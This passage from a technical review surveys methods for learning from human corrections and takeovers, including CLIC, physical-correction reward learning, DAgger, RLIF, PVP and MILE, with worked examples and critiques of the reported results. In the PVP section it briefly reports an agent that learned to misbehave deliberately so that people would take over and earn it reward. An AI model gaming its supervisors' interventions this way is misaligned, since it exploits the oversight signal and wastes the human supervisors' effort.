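Treating the correction as an exact target rules out 20°, the right answer. Treating it as a comparison covers only 10° and 15°, so a policy that usually picks 5°, the worst option, can still satisfy it. Treating it as a set keeps 20° but also 25°, so the agent needs more corrections to identify the right angle. If the teacher later says "less" at 25° and "more" at 15°, only 20° belongs to all three sets.

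The third row keeps the policy's existing preferences within the set and rescales them. CLIC calculates this target as

π_target(a | s) ∝ p(a ∈ A) × π(a | s)

and trains the policy by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from it:

KL(π_target ‖ π) = Σ π_target(a | s) log(π_target(a | s) / π(a | s)).

If membership of the set is all or nothing, this equals −log π(A | s), or −log 0.4 = 0.92 in the example. In practice CLIC blurs the boundary by giving each action a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_r − d_h)/T)) of belonging to the set, where d_r and d_h are its distances from a_r and a_h, and T sets the amount of blur. Multiplying by the current policy makes the updates conservative, which matters because a set can contain bad actions. When Li and colleagues instead gave every sampled action in the set equal weight, performance was much worse.

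Most robot actions have several dimensions, where half of all possible actions would be too large a set. For directions, CLIC instead uses a cone of actions that opens from near the robot's action towards the correction. The designer chooses the cone's width, which must be large enough to include the right action even if the teacher's aim is off. In a task of placing a square nut on a peg, success fell with cones narrower than 90° when the directions were 45° off, and with cones wider than 120° when the directions were accurate. For absolute corrections, CLIC can use a ball around the action the person supplied.

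A set can be wrong if e is too large. If the car steers 19° and the teacher says "more", a_h is 24° and the boundary lies at 21.5°, which excludes 20°. The boundary must therefore stay close to the robot's action when the teacher is making small adjustments. Li and colleagues also prove that the sets shrink until only optimal actions remain, provided that every set contains an optimal action and that the policy can still try any remaining bad action and have the teacher correct it. The proof covers repeated corrections in one state, so real robots depend on the neural network to generalise between similar states.

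### How well do sets work in simulation?

The main version of CLIC uses an energy-based policy. A network gives each action a in state s an energy E(s, a), and the probability of the action is proportional to exp(−E(s, a)). Such a policy can give high probability to two separate actions but not to their average, which would let the coffee robot pass the laptop on either side. But this flexibility also makes the policy prone to fitting mistakes in its training data.

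Li and colleagues tested CLIC on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target, placing the nut on its peg, moving a can to a bin, and lifting an object with two arms. A program acted as the teacher. At every second step, it gave feedback if the robot's action was far enough from its own. Some of the published averages do not match the results for the individual tasks, so the success rates below are recalculated from those results. The last column covers only the lifting task, in which the teacher corrected one arm at a time.

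| Method | Reads a correction as | Accurate action | Noisy action | 45° off | Direction only | One arm at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC with cones | Set | 95% | 91% | 88% | 93% | 99% |
| CLIC with balls | Set | 97% | 94% | 96% | 0% | 92% |
| Diffusion Policy | Exact target | 96% | 34% | 30% | 2% | 90% |
| Ambient Diffusion Policy | Corrupted target | – | 79% | 71% | 0% | 99% |
| Implicit behavioural cloning | Exact target | 58% | 20% | 32% | 18% | 0% |
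| Batched D-COACH | Recalculated target | – | – | – | 39% | 69% |
| Proxy value propagation | Comparison | 11% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

When the teacher's actions are accurate, sets have no real advantage over a good method that copies exact targets. Diffusion Policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, does just as well. The advantage of sets appears when the teacher's actions are imperfect. The comparison with implicit behavioural cloning is the most informative, because that method trains the same kind of energy-based network as CLIC. Proxy value propagation, a method for learning from interventions, also uses this kind of network, and its poor results are consistent with the concern that comparisons provide too few constraints.

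Choosing the right kind of set matters as much as using sets at all. Balls failed completely when the teacher gave only directions, because a small ball around a slightly better action excludes a correct action further away. Cones worked because they extend far enough to include it.

CLIC had some advantage because its designers matched the cone to the type of feedback, using 30° for accurate feedback and directions and 100° for noisy and partial feedback. Someone who did not know how reliable the teacher was would have to guess the angle, though the nut task suggests that anything from 90° to 120° would be reasonable. Ambient Diffusion Policy, which is designed for corrupted data, also had an advantage, since it used the correct actions to work out how the data had been corrupted. The noisy results for balls are harder to interpret because the paper lists a setting that, under its own formula,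 shrinks the ball to a single point, which is probably a misprint.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated directions were far more precise than "more" or "less". The teacher pointed exactly towards the right action, in up to 14 dimensions at once. A person who can press only one key at a time may be up to 45° off in two dimensions and more than 70° off in 14. The results in the "45° off" column don't establish whether CLIC would work with such errors, because the teacher in that test also supplied the correct size of the change.

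### CLIC on real robots

People also used CLIC to teach a real robot arm three tasks. In the first, the arm had to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. The teacher gave absolute corrections, and the researchers trained Diffusion Policy and implicit behavioural cloning on the same data. All three methods succeeded from the easy starting positions. From ten hard ones, CLIC succeeded 8 times, Diffusion Policy 3 times and implicit behavioural cloning once. CLIC did about as well when it also learned from the finished data set, so its lead did not depend on receiving corrections to its own mistakes. Ten attempts per method is a small sample.

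The other two tasks used a simpler version of CLIC that predicts a single best action. It takes about 13 milliseconds per training step, compared with about 200 for the version with cones, but it cannot represent two separate good actions. One task was to catch a ball swinging on a string, which is too fast for most people to demonstrate by remote control. The teacher instead gave occasional directions for the arm or the gripper, without having to correct both at once. After a 74-minute session, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and always within two attempts.

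In the last task, the robot poured marbles from a bottle into a small bowl. For the first 16 attempts, the teacher steered the bottle directly, because the robot had not learned anything yet and the teacher had to correct its movements in six dimensions. After that, the teacher switched to directional feedback for small adjustments. The success rate rose from 60% after 26 attempts to 90% after 41.

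## How can a correction reveal what a person wants?

Corrective COACH turns the correction "further left" directly into a new action. The correction is also evidence about the reward, because a person who asks for more distance presumably dislikes something about the agent passing close to the desk. If the agent can work out what the person dislikes, it can avoid it at a desk it has never seen.

Most methods that attempt this start from a list of features, which are numbers describing a path. For the coffee robot, these might be the distance it keeps from the laptop, the length of the path and how far the cup tilts. The reward of a path ξ is a weighted sum of its features:

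R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The designer chooses the features Φ, but only the person knows the weights θ. If Φ includes the features the person cares about, learning what the person wants means estimating θ.

### A correction as a choice

To learn from a correction, the robot needs a model of how people choose one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed the same model for almost every kind of feedback. The person picks an option c from a set C, and each option corresponds to a path ξ_c. Options with a higher reward are exponentially more likely:

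P(c | R) = exp(β R(ξ_c)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ_c′)), with the sum over all options c′ in C.

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random. If β is very large, they always choose the best option, so each choice rules out every reward under which another option would have been better. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF.

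Suppose the robot is about to carry the cup over the laptop for two seconds. The owner can do nothing, push the arm 15 cm aside, which leaves one second over the laptop, or push it 30 cm, which clears the laptop completely. The robot considers two possible rewards. Under both, every 15 cm of detour costs 1 point. Under one of them, every second over the laptop also costs 3 points. With β = 1, the model predicts:

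| What the owner does | Reward if the laptop matters | Probability | Reward if only the detour matters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | 2% | 0 | 67% |
| Pushes 15 cm | −4 | 12% | −1 | 24% |
| Pushes 30 cm | −2 | 87% | −2 | 9% |

If the robot starts with even odds that the laptop matters, a 30 cm push raises the probability to 91%. With β = 0.1, the same push raises it only to 57%.

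A push of 15 cm lowers the probability to 32%, even though it moves the cup away from the laptop, because an owner who cared would probably have pushed further. But perhaps the owner could not reach further. If the only options were to do nothing or to push 15 cm, the same push raises the probability to 77%. The robot rarely sees the options a person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong ones.

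The model also applies to feedback that does not look like a choice. It represents switching the robot off as choosing a path that stops at that point over one that continues as planned.

### From one push to new weights

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, built a robot that treats the push as information about the weights and replans the rest of the task. It works as follows:

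1. The robot plans the path ξ_R that has the highest reward under its current estimate θ̂.
2. When the person pushes, the robot guesses the path they intended: ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U. Here U contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros everywhere else, A⁻¹ spreads the resulting bend smoothly along the path, and μ sets its size.
3. The robot assumes that people choose paths with a high reward but avoid effort: P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²). This is the choice model with β = 1 and a cost λ for moving the arm a long way.
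4. To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide by an integral over every possible path. An approximation around ξ_R replaces this with exp(θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).
5. The robot also assumes that the true weights are probably near its starting estimate, following a bell curve with variance α.

Taking logarithms and dropping the effort term, which does not contain θ, the most probable weights after one push maximise

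θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / (2α).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)].

If the corrected path has more of some feature than the planned path, the robot raises that feature's weight. The learning rate α is the variance of the bell curve over the starting weights, so each push changes the weights more when the robot is less certain of where they should start.

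Suppose the features of the coffee robot's path all run from 0 to 1, and the robot initially gives weight to length and tilt but not to the laptop. The owner pushes the arm aside and accidentally tilts the cup.

| | Distance from laptop | Length | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path after the push | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Difference | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Weights before | 0 | −1 | −1 |
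| Weights after, with α = 1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

With the new weights, going over the laptop is worth −0.45. Taking the detour with a level cup is worth 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.38, so the robot goes around. It will also keep its distance from a second laptop further along the desk, which it would not do if it had only copied the corrected path.

But the robot now also penalizes tilting the cup less, and after five corrections with the same clumsy hand movement, the weight of tilt would be 0. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) address this in *Physical Interaction as Communication* by assuming that each push is about a single feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most. In the example, only the weight for the laptop changes, and the robot still takes the detour. This rule depends on how the designer scales the features. If the path's length were in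 centimetres and everything else ran from 0 to 1, nearly every push would seem to be about length.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original update by having people teach a seven-jointed arm to keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table, or stay away from a laptop. In all three tasks, people spent less time and effort correcting this arm than one that returned to its planned path after each push. The researchers chose the objectives and showed people the desired motion so that everyone had the same goal. The experiment therefore shows that pushes can convey a clear objective, but people with vaguer wishes may push less consistently.

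The update also treats each push as separate evidence. If the owner lifts the arm over a lamp and then moves it sideways, the robot may learn that the owner prefers the cup to be held high, although the lift was only a way to get past the lamp. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets connected corrections together for this reason.

### Coactive learning

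The same update appears in coactive learning, a framework developed by Shivaswamy and Joachims. A system proposes something, a person returns a somewhat better version, and the system adds the difference in features to its weights. Losey and colleagues note that the two updates are identical if the corrected path is the planned one with a single point moved. Coactive learning doesn't need a model of how people choose corrections, but each correction must be an improvement.

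Its guarantee is about regret, how much worse the proposed path is than the best one according to the person's true weights θ*. Suppose the estimate θ̂ starts at zero, α is 1, and the feature difference d has length at most D in every round.

The robot always proposes the path that scores highest under its current weights, so the corrected path scores no higher and θ̂ · d is at most 0. Since ‖θ̂ + d‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + 2θ̂ · d + ‖d‖², the squared length of θ̂ grows by at most D² per round, so after T rounds the length of θ̂ is at most D√T.

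By the person's weights, on the other hand, every correction is an improvement of θ* · d. These improvements add up to θ* · θ̂, which cannot exceed ‖θ*‖ × D√T. If each correction closes at least a fraction κ of the gap between the proposed path and the best one, then

average regret ≤ D‖θ*‖ / (κ√T).

So the person never has to demonstrate the best path. Corrections that close only a tenth of the gap are enough, though the bound is then ten times as high as with perfect corrections. Halving the bound takes four times as many corrections.

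A robot can have low regret and still have the wrong weights. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of update to a simulated pendulum and found that it could settle on the wrong weights while producing the right motion. As with other learned rewards, the error may show only when the task changes.

### What if only the direction counts?

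People can easily break the rule that each correction must be an improvement. Suppose the cup is 10 cm from where the owner wants it, and the owner pushes it straight towards that spot. Any push shorter than 20 cm brings it closer. When the cup is 1 cm away, the limit is 2 cm, so a 5 cm push that would have helped earlier now leaves the cup farther away. In the pendulum simulation, pushes of one size led to the right motion, but with pushes 25% larger the motion suddenly got worse after about 30 corrections. Pushes 20% smaller avoided this problem, but learning was slow.

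Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the size of the correction. They describe the person's wishes with a cost J to minimise instead of a reward to maximise, but the cost is still a weighted sum of features. A correction a only has to satisfy

−∇J(θ*) · a > 0,

where −∇J(θ*) is the direction in which the true cost falls fastest. This means that the correction must be within 90 degrees of the best direction. Half of all directions qualify, and this remains true however close the robot gets to the goal. Corrective COACH also receives only a direction, but it has to guess how far to change the action. Here the robot updates its weights, and its planner then works out the new path.

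Because the cost is a weighted sum, its slope at the current path is a linear function of the weights. The condition therefore becomes

h · θ* + b < 0,

where the robot can calculate h and b from its path and the correction. With two weights, this draws a line across the space of possible weights, and the true ones lie on a known side of it. With more weights, the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions.

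The boundary always runs through the robot's current guess. The robot's path is the best one under that guess, so if the guess were right, no small change would improve the path. Each correction therefore cuts the space at the current guess and discards one side.

### Two cuts

Suppose the robot has to learn how far from the laptop and how high above the desk to carry the cup. It knows that both numbers are between 0 and 40 cm. For a cup at distance x and height z, let the cost be

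J = ½x² + ½z² − θ₁x − θ₂z,

which is lowest at x = θ₁ and z = θ₂. The weights are then simply the preferred distance and height. The owner wants 33 cm and 12 cm.

The robot first guesses the middle of the range for both distance and height, 20 cm, and the owner says "further away". The condition reduces to θ₁ > 20, which removes the left half of the square below. The robot's next guess is the middle of what remains, a distance of 30 cm and a height of 20 cm. The owner then pushes the arm outwards and downwards by equal amounts. This gives (θ₁ − 30) − (θ₂ − 20) > 0, or θ₁ − θ₂ > 10, which cuts diagonally across the remaining rectangle and removes its upper left part.

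```
height (cm)
 40 | 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2
    | 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 2
    | 1 1 1 1 2 2 2 /
    | 1 1 1 1 2 2 / .
 20 | 1 1 1 1 2 / . .
    | 1 1 1 1 / . . .
    | 1 1 1 1 . . . .
    | 1 1 1 1 . . . .
  0 +-----------------
     0       20      40   distance from laptop (cm)

1 = removed by "further away"
2 = removed by "outwards and downwards"
. = still possible
```

After two corrections, a quarter of the square is left. The robot's next guess, 30 cm away and 10 cm high, is less than 4 cm from what the owner wants, although nobody has told it any distances.

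### Choosing the next guess

The robot can't control the angle of the next cut, because the person chooses the correction. If the robot's guess were near the edge of the region, a cut could remove only a small part of it. Jin and colleagues therefore use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region as the guess. Every cut then removes at least 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of weights, or at least half in the example with two weights.

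This leads to their convergence theorem. If every weight starts between −R and R, the volume of the region falls to (2ε)^r or less after at most

K = r log(R/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

corrections, where ε sets the desired accuracy. For the pendulum, with four weights, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 55 corrections. With ten weights and the same accuracy it would be 372, since K grows roughly with the square of the number of weights.

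The theorem limits the volume of the region, not the distance between the guess and the true weights. If the owner only ever says "further" or "closer", the region shrinks to a thin vertical strip around 33 cm. Its area approaches zero, but the height could still be anything from 0 to 40 cm, and the robot would keep carrying the cup 20 cm above the desk. The owner would presumably notice and correct the height eventually, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

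The theorem also requires every cut to be correct. One mistaken cut can permanently remove the true weights, although the robot can average several corrections before making a cut.

### Seventeen players and a quadrotor

Jin and colleagues tested the method with 17 volunteers from Purdue University's engineering college. The volunteers taught a robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle in one computer game, and a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, to fly through a gate and land in another. They pressed keys to correct the robot's motion, and after each attempt the robot planned a new motion. Everyone played five rounds of each game with the cutting method and five with the feature-difference update, which also used the size of the correction. A round failed if the arm needed more than 20 corrections or the quadrotor more than 15.

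| | Arm, direction only | Arm, with size | Quadrotor, direction only | Quadrotor, with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 98% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in early failures with the quadrotor. Ten of the 17 people said the robot with the cutting method felt much "smarter".

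The two methods differ in how they update as well as in whether they use the size of a correction, so comparing them can't show how much of the benefit came from ignoring size. The cutting method can jump across a large part of the space after one correction, while the other method moves by a fixed fraction of the feature difference. People also had to express size by how long they held down a key, which is less natural than pushing a real arm harder.

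People needed far fewer corrections than the theorem allows because they only had to get the robot past the obstacle. In simulation, the motion was right after about 10 corrections, while the weights took about 20 to become right. The games therefore provide little evidence of whether the robot learned what people wanted. The robot's features were the joint angles of the arm or the position of the quadrotor, the squares of these values, and a measure of motor effort. None referred to the obstacle or the gate. The robot therefore learned weights that produced a suitable route, and if someone moved the gate, those weights would still send the quadrotor to the old place.

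The method also worked on a real quadrotor, a Parrot Mambo, with one person who had practised in the game. On the first flight, the quadrotor missed the gate to the right, and the person steered it left. On the second, it flew too low, and the person pushed it up. On the third, it came too close to the left post, and the person pressed the key to steer it right before an emergency stop ended the flight. On the fourth, it went through the gate and landed on the target. Three corrections were enough, though this was a single run.

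### What does the moment of a correction add?

All these methods use what the person changed but not when they changed it. Suppose the owner grabs the arm when it is halfway to the laptop. The owner at least tolerated the first half of the motion, and something about the next part was bad enough to make them act.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, looked for this information in recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes. They trained a network to predict when a person would intervene, given the arm's motion and the hole the shape belonged in. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the time of an intervention to the likely goal:

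P(goal | time, motion) ∝ P(time | goal, motion).

They combined this timing estimate with a second one based on where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it. For corrections in the first 90% of the planned path, the combination located the goal better than either estimate alone. When the researchers included later corrections, the combination did worse than place and direction alone. Timing also didn't help once the correction was over, because people usually let go of the arm very close to the goal.

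Timing therefore helps mainly in guessing early where a correction is heading, but most people in this task did not correct the robot early. Only about a quarter of the roughly 3,600 corrections came in the first 90% of the path.

The study also tests the usual assumption that people intervene because a path has a low reward. A network given only the path's efficiency predicted interventions less accurately than one also given information about whether the motion was smooth, direct and easy to interpret. People may therefore stop a robot because its motion is confusing, even if it is on course to succeed.

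### Preferences before and after

A later study turns the same kind of data into preferences. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used the 876 corrections from the first 90% of the path. They tried several ways of making pairs in which one behaviour should have a higher value than the other:

- After the intervention, the corrected path is better than the rest of the planned one. The comparison can use the average over each path, or match the paths at 30 points.
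- Before the intervention, things get steadily worse, so each moment is better than the next.
- Alternatively, things improve up to some peak and then get worse until the person steps in.

They fitted a value function to these pairs, either as a weighted sum of features or as a small neural network. The table shows how far the resulting estimate of the goal was from the true one, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and how far the neural network's values were off in predicting the time left until the person intervened. Lower is better in every column.

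| Pairs | Goal error, weighted sum | Goal error, neural network | Error in predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over planned path, average | 1.70 | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected path over planned path, 30 points | 1.57 | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steadily worse before the intervention | 2.10 | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Better, then worse before the intervention | 2.57 | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The weighted sum did much worse than the neural network with every kind of pair. The methods above all assume a weighted sum, so they may have the same weakness, although the features here described the quality of the motion and might not suit such a simple formula.

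Wang and Fitzgerald also combined the 30-point comparison with the "steadily worse" pairs and concluded that the two sources complement each other. The evidence for this is weak. The combination did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections were not in the training data, but it was not significantly better than the "steadily worse" pairs alone on either task. The robot could learn a surprising amount about the goal from the motion that people interrupted, without using the correction itself.

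However, training also relied on knowing the correct goal, because the researchers adjusted the value function so that the preference pairs pointed to it. A robot in a new home would not have this information to train on. The study also did not use the learned values to control a robot, so it is not yet clear whether they would reduce how many corrections people have to make.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

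Even a perfectly timed push can leave it unclear what the owner wants. When the owner pushes the robot arm away from the laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the desk, takes a longer path and changes its posture. If a cup always stands next to the laptop, more pushes won't show which of the two the owner is worried about.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that people correct the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot repeats the same motion in a virtual version of the room while the person moves objects around until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves the laptop out of the way and leaves the cup where it is, the laptop must have been the problem, since nothing else changed. People can also express preferences that don't involve the arm, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop when both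 are on the desk.

The FERRET system learns new features from examples called traces. In each trace, the person starts with a clearly bad situation and gradually makes it acceptable by moving either the robot's arm or an object. A neural network learns to output a number that falls along the trace, using the Bradley-Terry formula. One version describes the scene by the position of each object relative to the robot's hand. Moving a laptop 20 cm to the left then gives the same description as moving the hand 20 cm to the right, so the network can learn from both kinds of trace. Another version receives the positions as a graph of connected objects and must learn which relations matter.

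When the task was only to avoid a laptop, every version could learn this from movements of the arm. When there was a cup next to the laptop, they all learned instead to avoid the area where the two objects had been. After traces in which the laptop moved away, the version with relative positions learned to avoid the laptop itself. The graph versions avoided too large an area, and FERL, an earlier method that FERRET builds on, did not connect the feature with the laptop at all.

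Ngui and colleagues also taught the robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The graph versions did best at ignoring the laptop when the cup was closed. This test used movements of the arm rather than edits to the scene, so it is evidence for the way FERRET describes objects but not for the new kind of feedback.

The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study. Other people may not edit a scene so neatly. Someone who wants the arm to stay away from the edge of the desk might move the laptop because it is easier to move than the desk. The robot would then wrongly attribute the correction to the laptop, just as it misread the 15 cm push from an owner who could not reach any further. In both cases, the robot assumes that the person had options they did not have.

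## What does an agent learn when a person takes over?

When an owner grabs the robot arm, steers it around the laptop and lets go, the robot gets a short demonstration that starts where its own behaviour was going wrong. Recordings of the owner delivering coffee from start to finish contain few such recoveries, because a competent owner rarely makes a mistake that needs correcting. This is why copying recorded demonstrations often fails on long tasks.

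### How small errors add up

Suppose the robot learns by behavioural cloning and picks a wrong movement 1% of the time in the states that appear in the recordings. The first mistake takes the arm to a place the owner never visited, and the recordings don't show what to do there. If the arm never finds its way back, every later movement is wrong. The chance of having gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to an average of about 37 wrong movements over 100 steps, compared with 1 if the arm recovered immediately after each mistake. With an error rate of 0.1%, the robot makes about 5 wrong movements in 100 steps and 19 in 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the mistakes.

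Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit. If ε is the learner's error rate in the expert's states, T is the number of steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost J satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit on the extra cost is 100, which is already the most that 100 steps can cost. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which a second error can cancel the first. With the same numbers, that example gives about 29 mistakes.

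Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert demonstrates the task and the learner copies the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task, and the expert names the right action for every state it reaches.
3. The learner trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

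J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uεT + a constant.

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes every action after it. If u = 1, the term uεT comes to 1 instead of 100. If the arm needs five steps to get back on course, and each adds 1 to the cost, the term comes to 5. But if one wrong movement spills the coffee and ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again. DAgger therefore helps with mistakes that an expert could repair.

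The comparison between 100 and 1 also overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε means something different in each bound. In the first, it is the error rate in the states the expert visits. In the second, it is the error rate in the states the learner reaches, where the right action may be harder to learn.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game set on a floating track, with a person as the expert. Extra laps of ordinary demonstrations did not help, because the laps were all alike and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, behavioural cloning left Mario stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance and never demonstrated what to do right next to one. On-policy distillation applies the same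 idea to language models by training a model on a teacher's judgments of its own output.

### Letting the person choose the moment

DAgger is hard for a human expert to use. People rely on the car's response to steer well, but a driver who has to turn the wheel "correctly" while the computer steers gets no response, or a delayed and partial one if control keeps switching between them.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take control and when to return it. It records the person's actions only while the person is driving, and the learner trains on these recoveries together with the original demonstrations.

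Kelly and colleagues taught a car to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance became unstable in later rounds as the learner took over more of the driving. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, behavioural cloning led to one collision and six departures from the road, DAgger led to one collision and one departure, and HG-DAgger led to neither. Judging by the crash rates, behavioural cloning and DAgger were each tested over only about a kilometre of driving, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing.

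The timing of takeovers also helped to predict risk. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers measured how much these disagreed whenever the driver stepped in. They averaged the last quarter of these measurements to get a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states where disagreement was below the threshold had a twelfth as many collisions per metre as cars that started above it.

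### Three readings of one takeover

Suppose the robot chooses action a_r, which would carry the cup over the laptop, and the owner takes over with action a_h, which steers it left. An algorithm can draw at least three conclusions from this:

- The robot should do what the owner did. HG-DAgger copies the owner's actions, typically by minimising −log π(a_h | s) over the steps the owner controlled.
- The robot was doing badly. RLIF gives a reward of −1 for the step just before the takeover and 0 for every other step.
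- The owner's action was better than the robot's. Proxy value propagation (PVP) minimises (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_r) + 1)², which pushes the value of the owner's action towards 1 and that of the robot's towards −1.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver teaches the car to brake hard at the last moment. RLIF uses reinforcement learning to carry the −1 reward for the intervention back to earlier steps, so the car can learn to avoid the situation altogether. The driver does not have to drive well but must recognize when something is wrong, including when the car is too slow, because a car that is never interrupted while standing still receives no penalty for staying there.

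In simulation, Luo and colleagues separated an expert's skill at the task from its skill at judging the robot's actions. The simulated expert took over with 95% probability when a reference value function rated the expert's action clearly above the robot's, and with 5% probability otherwise. On a walking task where 100 was a good score, an expert that could only reach about 20 trained a robot to 103 with RLIF and to 12 with HG-DAgger. This expert walked poorly but judged walking well, which is the combination that suits RLIF best. When the expert instead took over at random moments, RLIF reached only 19. Robots also did worse when the value function was less accurate.

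Luo and colleagues also derive a bound for RLIF that is never higher than their bound for DAgger, and conclude that RLIF is at least as good. But comparing upper bounds does not show which method does better on a particular task, and the proof assumes that the expert would never interrupt a robot that acted as the expert does. The real-robot results are more persuasive. A person intervened with a 3D mouse while a robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and after 20 minutes the arm succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

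Proxy value propagation (PVP) uses both the person's action and the agent's action that it replaced. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, first considered rewarding the person's actions with +1 and the agent's rejected actions with −1. But ordinary value learning needs to know which state follows an action, and that is unknown for a rejected action because the agent never carried it out. When only the +1 reward was used, the agent learned to misbehave so that people would take over.

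PVP avoids this by setting the two values directly. It then spreads them to other steps with a Q-learning loss that has no reward in it:

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))², with the maximum over the next actions a′.

This passes information to steps that nobody labelled, but it can also give a high value to the step that caused the trouble. If γ = 0.9 and the person's action in a state is worth 1, the step that led into that state gets a target of 0.9.

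PVP still worked well in driving simulators. After 40,000 steps, of which a person controlled 37%, the car completed 86% of test drives. HG-DAgger managed 5% with far more human driving, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that was given the designer's reward managed 70% after a million steps. Without the Q-learning loss, PVP's success rate fell to 22%. These comparisons are rough, because Peng and colleagues ran some methods fewer times than others and reported the best version of each agent saved during training. People also rated the PVP agent as less stressful to supervise than the others, partly because it always takes its best action. Other agents varied their actions at random, which made them jittery and hard to correct. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the agent learns less well when the person drives poorly.

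### What if nobody steps in?

HG-DAgger discards every step on which the person leaves the agent alone, although silence can be evidence too. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to step in or hold back. The person compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do, and steps in if the difference outweighs the effort:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − expected Q of the robot's action − c).

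Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and c is the effort of stepping in. The person has to rely on expectations because a robot can't announce every movement in advance.

Suppose the owner is 90% sure that the robot will go over the laptop, and c = 1. If going around is 2 points better, taking over gains 1.8 points on average, so the owner takes over with probability Φ(0.8) = 79% and stays out 21% of the time. If both routes are equally good, the owner stays out 84% of the time. When the owner stays out, the robot should therefore multiply its odds that the laptop doesn't matter by 4. If stepping in takes so much effort that c = 3, the owner stays out 88% of the time when going around is better and nearly 100% when the routes are equal, so the robot learns almost nothing from the owner's silence. It also learns little if the owner expected it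 to go around.

MILE doesn't need to know the values Q. It assumes that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), so a difference in value equals a difference in log-probability:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s).

The policy network can therefore supply these differences itself, while a second network represents what the person expects the robot to do. For continuous actions, half of the loss measures how well the two networks predict whether the person takes over at each step, which is how the policy learns from steps where the person does not intervene. The other half is −log π(a_h | s) for the takeovers.

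In four simulated tasks, MILE learned from 15 episodes and matched or beat the best of the other methods. But the simulated person in these tests used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which gave MILE an advantage that a real person might not.

### When and how people take over

RLIF's simulated expert and MILE both assume that people react to the quality of the robot's current action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this by having eight people with remote-control experience supervise a simulated arm on three tasks. They measured the quality of each action using a reference policy and value function trained by reinforcement learning.

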